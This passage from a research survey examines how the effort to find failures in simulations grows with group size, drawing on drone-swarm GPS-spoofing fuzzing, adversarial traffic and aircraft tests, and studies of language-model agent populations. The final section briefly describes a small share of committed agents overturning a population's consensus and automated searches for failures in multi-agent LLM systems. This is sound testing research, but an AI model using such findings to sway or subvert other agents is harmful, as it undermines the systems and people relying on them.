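The search effort also depends on how many agents the failure needs, which testers seldom know in advance. They could get around this by planting failures that need a known number of agents. For example, they could alter the driving software so that it crashes only when two particular cars brake at the same moment, and then repeat the test with a fault that needs three. If they perturbed the same number of cars in both tests, they could measure how much effort the extra required agent adds. They could also measure the effect of irrelevant agents by perturbing more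 cars without changing the fault.

Even a well-controlled test with two to six agents needs many searches to tell exponential from polynomial growth. Suppose the average number of runs to the first failure is 81 times as high with six perturbed agents as with two. The average could be tripling with each added agent or growing with the fourth power of the number of agents. With four agents, it would be 9 times as high as with two in the first case and 16 times as high in the second. If the number of runs varies between searches as much as it does in random sampling, 25 searches per agent count give each average a relative error of about 20%, which is barely small enough to tell 9 from 16. With 100 searches per count, the error falls to 10% and the difference becomes clear.

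## What have experiments with larger groups measured?

Most experiments with more than six agents perturb only one or a few of them. They show how well a search works in a crowded simulation, but provide little evidence about how the amount of searching needed grows with the number of perturbed agents.

### Swarms of 5, 10 and 15 drones

In *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026), Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman measured how much effort a failure search takes at three group sizes. They tested the control algorithm that each drone in a swarm runs to reach its destination, stay with the group and avoid collisions. The search gives one drone a false GPS position for part of a flight. The other drones respond to its apparent movements, which may cause one of them to hit an obstacle. A collision counts only if it involves a drone other than the one given the false position.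 Without a false position, none of the simulated flights ended in a collision.

The search has to choose which drone to perturb and which other drone to make crash. $N$ drones form $N(N-1)$ such pairs, which is 20 for five drones, 90 for ten and 210 for fifteen. A program called SwarmFuzzGraph picks the most promising ones:

1. It simulates one flight without a disturbance and records where every drone goes.
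2. It builds a graph whose points are the drones and whose links have weights for how strongly one drone influences another.
3. It scores each drone's influence with PageRank, a method best known for ranking web pages.
4. It ranks the possible victims by how close they came to the obstacle, and matches each one with the most influential partner.

Each victim now has one partner, so a group of 15 drones has about 15 pairs to try instead of 210. For each pair, the program adjusts the timing of the disturbance based on how close the victim comes to the obstacle. Each adjustment requires another simulated flight, which takes about two minutes.

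Yao and colleagues searched 100 missions for each combination of swarm size and disturbance size. The find rate is the share of missions in which the search found a collision.

| Drones present | Average runs, smaller disturbance | Find rate, smaller disturbance | Average runs, larger disturbance | Find rate, larger disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.33 | 21% | 6.93 | 49% |
| 10 | 9.30 | 36% | 9.91 | 59% |
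| 15 | 12.65 | 54% | 13.47 | 74% |

Tripling the number of drones roughly doubled the number of runs. Each added drone required another 0.6 to 0.7 runs, and the find rate also rose.

Yao and colleagues then removed parts of the program to see how much each contributed. They did this with five drones and the larger disturbance.

| Method | Find rate | Average runs |
|---|---|---|
| Graph and guided timing | 49% | 6.93 |
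| Guided timing, random pairs | 5% | 6.75 |
| Graph, random timing | 12% | 19.85 |
| Random pairs and timing | 8% | 19.52 |

In a comparison that covered only five-drone swarms, using the graph to choose influential pairs raised the find rate about tenfold without adding many runs, and guided timing cut the number of runs by almost two thirds. The graph may help even more in larger swarms, because a random choice is then made from more pairs. Five drones form 20 pairs, while 15 drones form 210.

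#### Is the growth really linear?

Three swarm sizes are too few to tell whether the number of runs grows linearly or exponentially. For the smaller disturbance, a straight line through the results for 5 and 10 drones predicts 12.3 runs for 15 drones, while exponential growth of 8% per drone fits the same two results and predicts 13.7. The measured value was 12.65, which is closer to the line. For the larger disturbance, the measured value was almost exactly halfway between the two predictions. The difference would be obvious with 100 drones, where the line predicts about 63 runs and the exponential curve about 9,500.

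The averages are also hard to interpret because the program tries each pair at most 20 times. With random timing, the average was close to 20 runs even though few searches succeeded, so it probably includes unsuccessful searches that reached the limit. With guided timing and random pairs, 95% of searches were unsuccessful after an average of fewer than seven runs, so a low average can mean that searches stopped early without succeeding.

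Yao and colleagues do not say whether their averages for the three swarm sizes include unsuccessful searches. If they do, dividing each average by the find rate gives the number of runs per collision found. For the smaller disturbance, this number falls from 30 with five drones to 26 with ten and 23 with fifteen. For the larger one, it rises from 14 to 17 and then 18. If the averages include only successful searches, the 20-run limit excludes any that would have needed more runs. This would affect the largest swarm most and make the growth look slower than it is.

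The number of different failures per mission rose with swarm size, but larger swarms were also denser because all the drones started within the same 50-metre range. Testers could separate the effect of crowding from the effect of having more pairs of drones to choose from by enlarging the starting area as they added drones.

Most importantly, the search perturbs only one drone at a time. Adding a drone gives it more pairs of perturbed drone and victim to consider, but does not multiply the number of joint disturbances. The search also cannot find a failure that requires false positions for two drones at once. If it perturbed two drones, there would be 30 ways to choose them and a victim in a swarm of five, and 1,365 in a swarm of fifteen. This growth is still polynomial, but the search would also have to coordinate the timing of the two disturbances.

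#### Checking every pair

SwarmFuzzGraph found no failures in a second control algorithm, Olfati-Saber. Yao and colleagues attribute this partly to the graph, whose estimates of influence can be wrong when drones interact in a different pattern. They therefore developed SwarmFuzzBinary, which checks every pair by simulation.

For each pair, this program compares a flight without a disturbance to one with a disturbance throughout. If the victim passes the obstacle on opposite sides in the two flights, a disturbance of some intermediate length should make it hit the obstacle. The program finds that length by repeatedly halving the range of possible lengths. Narrowing a two-minute range to about one second takes seven runs, however many drones are present.

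On the first control algorithm, SwarmFuzzBinary needed roughly 40 runs per mission on average, 4.2 times as many as SwarmFuzzGraph. Its average find rate was 60.2%, compared with 48.8% for SwarmFuzzGraph. The difference in find rate depended on swarm size. For the larger disturbance, both programs found collisions in 49% of missions with five drones, but with fifteen drones, SwarmFuzzBinary found them in 94% of missions and SwarmFuzzGraph in 74%.

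On the Olfati-Saber algorithm, SwarmFuzzBinary's find rate rose from 61% with five drones to 97% with fifteen for the smaller disturbance, and from 75% to 100% for the larger one. SwarmFuzzBinary needed 2.5 times as many runs as on the first algorithm because drones could also collide with each other, which gave it more pairs to investigate. With fifteen drones and one obstacle, there are 15 possible pairs of a drone and the obstacle and 105 possible pairs of drones.

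Testers may be able to check every pair without a separate run for each one. A run with one perturbed drone shows how all the others react, so 15 runs, one per drone, can cover all 210 pairs for one direction of disturbance. The number of runs for this stage grows linearly with the number of drones, even though the number of pairs grows quadratically.

### One adversarial car in heavy traffic

The dense-traffic test in *ScenePilot* also perturbed only one vehicle. The method trains an adversarial car to cause collisions that the driverless car could physically have avoided. The test added 30 or 50 vehicles, driven by the simulator's ordinary traffic program, to left-turn scenarios that the method had already generated. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision for three driving controllers, each named after the learning algorithm that trained it.

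| Added vehicles | SAC | PPO | TD3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 83% | 85% | 89% |
| 30 | 99% | 84% | 89% | 91% |
| 50 | 99% | 85% | 88% | 91% |

The researchers did not repeat the search after adding the vehicles, so the near-constant rates do not show how much searching it takes to find an attack in heavy traffic.

The choice of controllers may also explain why the added traffic mattered so little. Each controller receives only four inputs: the distance to the next point on its route, its forward speed, its turning speed, and whether a vehicle is in front of it. Adding fifty vehicles can directly change only the last of these. Driving software that tracks every nearby vehicle might react differently.

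These controllers also crash easily. In a separate left-turn test, the researchers generated 100 scenarios against the simulator's built-in autopilot, then replayed them with other driving software. The autopilot crashed in 11% of them and the SAC controller in 79%. Testing more capable software would make it clearer whether added traffic makes failures easier or harder to find.

### Altering a few manoeuvres on a motorway

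Accelerated highway testing estimates how often a driverless car would crash in ordinary traffic. It uses importance sampling but changes the behaviour of only a few vehicles at a few moments. Feng, Yan and colleagues developed the approach in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021), using recordings of real drivers in Michigan.

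In their simulation, each surrounding vehicle chooses one of 33 manoeuvres every second: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 accelerations. The eight nearest vehicles therefore have 33⁸, or about 1.4 trillion, joint disturbances. Altering at most one of these vehicles at a time leaves 8 × 33 = 264 options. The method works as follows:

1. For each manoeuvre of each nearby vehicle, it multiplies the ordinary probability of the manoeuvre by the estimated probability that it would lead to a crash. Feng and colleagues call the result the manoeuvre's criticality.
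2. It adds up the criticalities for each vehicle and selects the vehicle with the highest total, if that total exceeds a threshold.
3. It chooses that vehicle's manoeuvre from a mixture of the ordinary probabilities and the criticalities. All other vehicles behave normally.
4. It weights each crash to correct for the altered probabilities.

Suppose a vehicle cuts in with probability 0.001, and cutting in would cause a crash 30% of the time. The criticality of cutting in is the product, 0.0003. If the vehicle also brakes hard with probability 0.01, and this would cause a crash 0.5% of the time, the criticality of braking hard is 0.00005. If no other manoeuvre is dangerous, cutting in accounts for 86% of the total criticality. An equal mixture of the original probabilities and these criticality shares then makes the vehicle cut in about 43% of the time instead of 0.1%, and a crash that follows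 gets a weight of about 0.0023.

In tests of two driving programs, the method altered 6.51 and 5.43 manoeuvres per mile, or 1.7% and 1.5% of those made by nearby vehicles. Leaving the rest unchanged avoids the exponential growth in testing that importance sampling would require if it altered every vehicle. Feng and colleagues prove that efficiency depends on the small set of altered variables when those variables account for the rare event. They argue that traffic meets this condition because most accidents involve few vehicles. In the United States in 2018, crashes involving one or two vehicles caused about 91.5% of fatal motor vehicle crash injuries.

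Because the method evaluates each vehicle's manoeuvre separately, nothing in it makes collisions like the one in the earlier merging example more common. Several vehicles can still contribute to a crash if they act one after another. In one crash it produced, two vehicles changed lanes towards the driverless car in turn before a third cut in front of it.

#### How much faster is it?

In 2021, Feng and colleagues simulated 400-metre drives until the margin of error of the crash rate was 30% of the estimate. Testing one driving program took 43.9 million drives in ordinary traffic and 87,400 with the accelerated method, a speed-up of about 500 times. Testing the other took 141 million and 23,200, a speed-up of about 6,000 times.

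These speed-ups are imprecise. When Feng and colleagues repeated the tests ten times with three mixtures of probabilities, the average number of drives ranged from 114,000 to 185,000 for the first program and from 2,270 to 9,400 for the second, which correspond to speed-ups of about 240 to 385 and 15,000 to 62,000. The two programs therefore differ by more than any effect of traffic density that such a test could easily detect.

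*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) replaced the rule for choosing manoeuvres with a neural network. Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly for this task because almost every moment of driving is harmless and provides no useful information about crashes. Dense reinforcement learning discards the harmless moments and trains the network on the rest.

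One of their experiments let the network control all eight nearest vehicles and rewarded it for causing crashes. Dense reinforcement learning, which discarded 99.3% of the simulated steps, learned to make crashes more common, while ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress on the same task. In one crash, three vehicles surrounded the driverless car. One cut in, another changed lanes and the third accelerated. A search over eight vehicles can therefore find coordinated attacks. But Feng and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with fewer controlled vehicles, so it does not show how the computation needed for training grows with the number of vehicles.

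They also used dense reinforcement learning to estimate crash rates on simulated motorways. The table gives the number of drives needed for a 30% margin of error.

| Road and length of drive | Ordinary traffic | Accelerated method | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three lanes, 400 m | 100 million | 44,000 | 2,300 |
| Two lanes, 2 km | 48 million | 24,000 | 2,000 |
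| Three lanes, 2 km | 25 million | 17,000 | 1,500 |
| Two lanes, 4 km | 29 million | 13,000 | 2,200 |
| Three lanes, 4 km | 9.4 million | 4,500 | 2,100 |
| Three lanes, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |

A third lane reduced the number of drives needed under both methods, so the speed-up changed little. Based on the numbers for ordinary traffic, crashes were two to three times as common per drive with three lanes. A third lane also changes how vehicles can move, so these results do not isolate the effect of adding vehicles.

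Lengthening the drives shows how the amount of simulation needed grows with the number of steps. On three lanes, when each drive was made 62.5 times as long, from 400 metres to 25 kilometres, the total distance that the accelerated method had to simulate rose only from about 18,000 to 45,000 kilometres. Altering the traffic at every step would probably have made this total grow much faster.

The speed-up was much larger for finding a single crash than for estimating the crash rate. On the two-lane road with 400-metre drives, the accelerated method produced a crash in 0.321% of drives, compared with 0.0000158% in ordinary traffic. Finding the first crash would therefore take about 310 drives on average instead of 6.3 million, a 20,000-fold speed-up. The speed-up for estimating the crash rate was only 2,100-fold because the crashes had unequal weights. These counts exclude the simulations used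 to train the network.

Feng and colleagues also tested a real driverless car on two tracks, with simulated vehicles added to what it perceived. They needed 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other, compared with an estimated 25 million and 21 million in ordinary traffic. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* continued this work in 2024.

### One, two and five adversarial aircraft

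In *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance* (2023), Guo, Brittain and Wei tested a neural network that keeps simulated aircraft apart by adjusting their speeds. Thirty aircraft flew through the airspace in each run, and one, two or five of them were perturbed to act as adversaries. The aircraft entered several minutes apart, so fewer than 30 were present at any one time.

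Every 12 seconds, each adversary could slow down, speed up or keep its speed. Five adversaries could therefore choose among 3⁵ = 243 joint disturbances each time, compared with three for one. The adversaries learned a shared strategy, but each chose its own action using information about itself and the five nearest aircraft. The table compares these trained adversaries with ones that chose actions at random. Each figure is the average number of aircraft per run that came into conflict with another aircraft, over 200 runs.

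| Adversarial aircraft | Learned actions | Random actions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.02 | 1.20 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 3.89 | 2.12 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 5.30 | 5.20 | 1.02 |

Adding adversaries caused more conflicts, but with five adversaries, learning gave almost no advantage over random actions. Five adversaries may be harder to train, or five aircraft acting randomly may already disrupt the traffic so much that learning can add little disruption.

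A further test by Guo and colleagues makes both explanations less convincing. They added one aircraft that could not sense the others and flew at a constant speed. With five adversaries, the average for learned actions rose from 5.30 to 9.11, while the average for random actions rose only from 5.20 to 5.56. Five adversaries can therefore learn to cause far more conflicts than random actions do, so the earlier result may reflect an unsuccessful training attempt. Repeating the training several times for each number of adversaries would help settle this.

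The adversaries also had little need to cooperate, because each received a reward for getting close to any other aircraft and could succeed by itself. The experiment counts conflicts after training, so it does not measure how many runs it took to find the first one.

### Populations of language-model agents

Studies of language models have simulated much larger groups, but usually to observe how the group behaves rather than to search for failures. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated between 1,000 and 100,000 agents that try to agree on one of two words. The agents follow response probabilities that researchers had extracted from four older models, including GPT-4o. Passaro and colleagues measured the time to agreement at four population sizes. With 10,000 agents only, they also made some agents always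 use the losing word and looked for the smallest share that could overturn an established choice in at least half of runs. In the network with the most uneven connections, the median share was 3% if these agents were the best connected, 16% if they were placed at random and 35% if they were the least connected.

This search needs few runs because it varies only the share of agents, not each agent's behaviour. Repeated halving finds the share to within one percentage point in about seven steps. At 200 runs per step, that is about 1,400 runs for a population of any size, although each run takes longer in a larger population.

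Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had groups of 720 agents recommend songs after seeing how often earlier agents had recommended each one. They measured how far the recommendations departed from independent choices and how much they varied between groups, but used only one group size for this. Hui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE*, searched for failures in 16 applications, each built from several language-model agents. Their program varied the users' requests, the agents' descriptions and the order in which agents acted, and found 61 failures specific to multi-agent systems. None of these studies measured how the number of runs needed to find a first failure changes with group size, and such a measurement may not exist yet.

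### Comparing the larger groups

Among these experiments, only the drone study measures the cost of a search at several group sizes. The others measure how often failures occur, how many runs an estimate needs, or how a population behaves.

| Study | Agents present | Perturbed agents | Measure | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, graph-guided | 5, 10, 15 drones | 1 | Runs per search | Roughly doubled from 5 to 15 drones |
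| Yao and colleagues, every pair | 5, 10, 15 drones | 1 | Runs per search | Rose with swarm size, 4.2 times the graph-guided cost on average |
| *ScenePilot* | 0, 30, 50 added vehicles | 1 | Collision rate, no new search | 89%, 91%, 91% |
| Feng and colleagues, 2021 | Motorway traffic, eight nearest vehicles considered | At most 1 per step | Drives to estimate the crash rate | 500 and 6,000 times fewer than Monte Carlo, group size not varied |
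| Feng and colleagues, 2023 | Traffic on two or three lanes | Selected vehicles at selected moments | Drives to estimate the crash rate | Fewer with three lanes, similar speed-up |
| Guo and colleagues | 30 aircraft per run, fewer at once | 1, 2, 5 | Aircraft in conflict per run | 2.02, 3.89, 5.30 |
| Passaro and colleagues | 10,000 language-model agents | Varying share | Share needed to overturn a choice | Measured at one population size |
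| Hashemi and colleagues | 720 language-model agents | None | Departure from independent choices | Measured at one group size |
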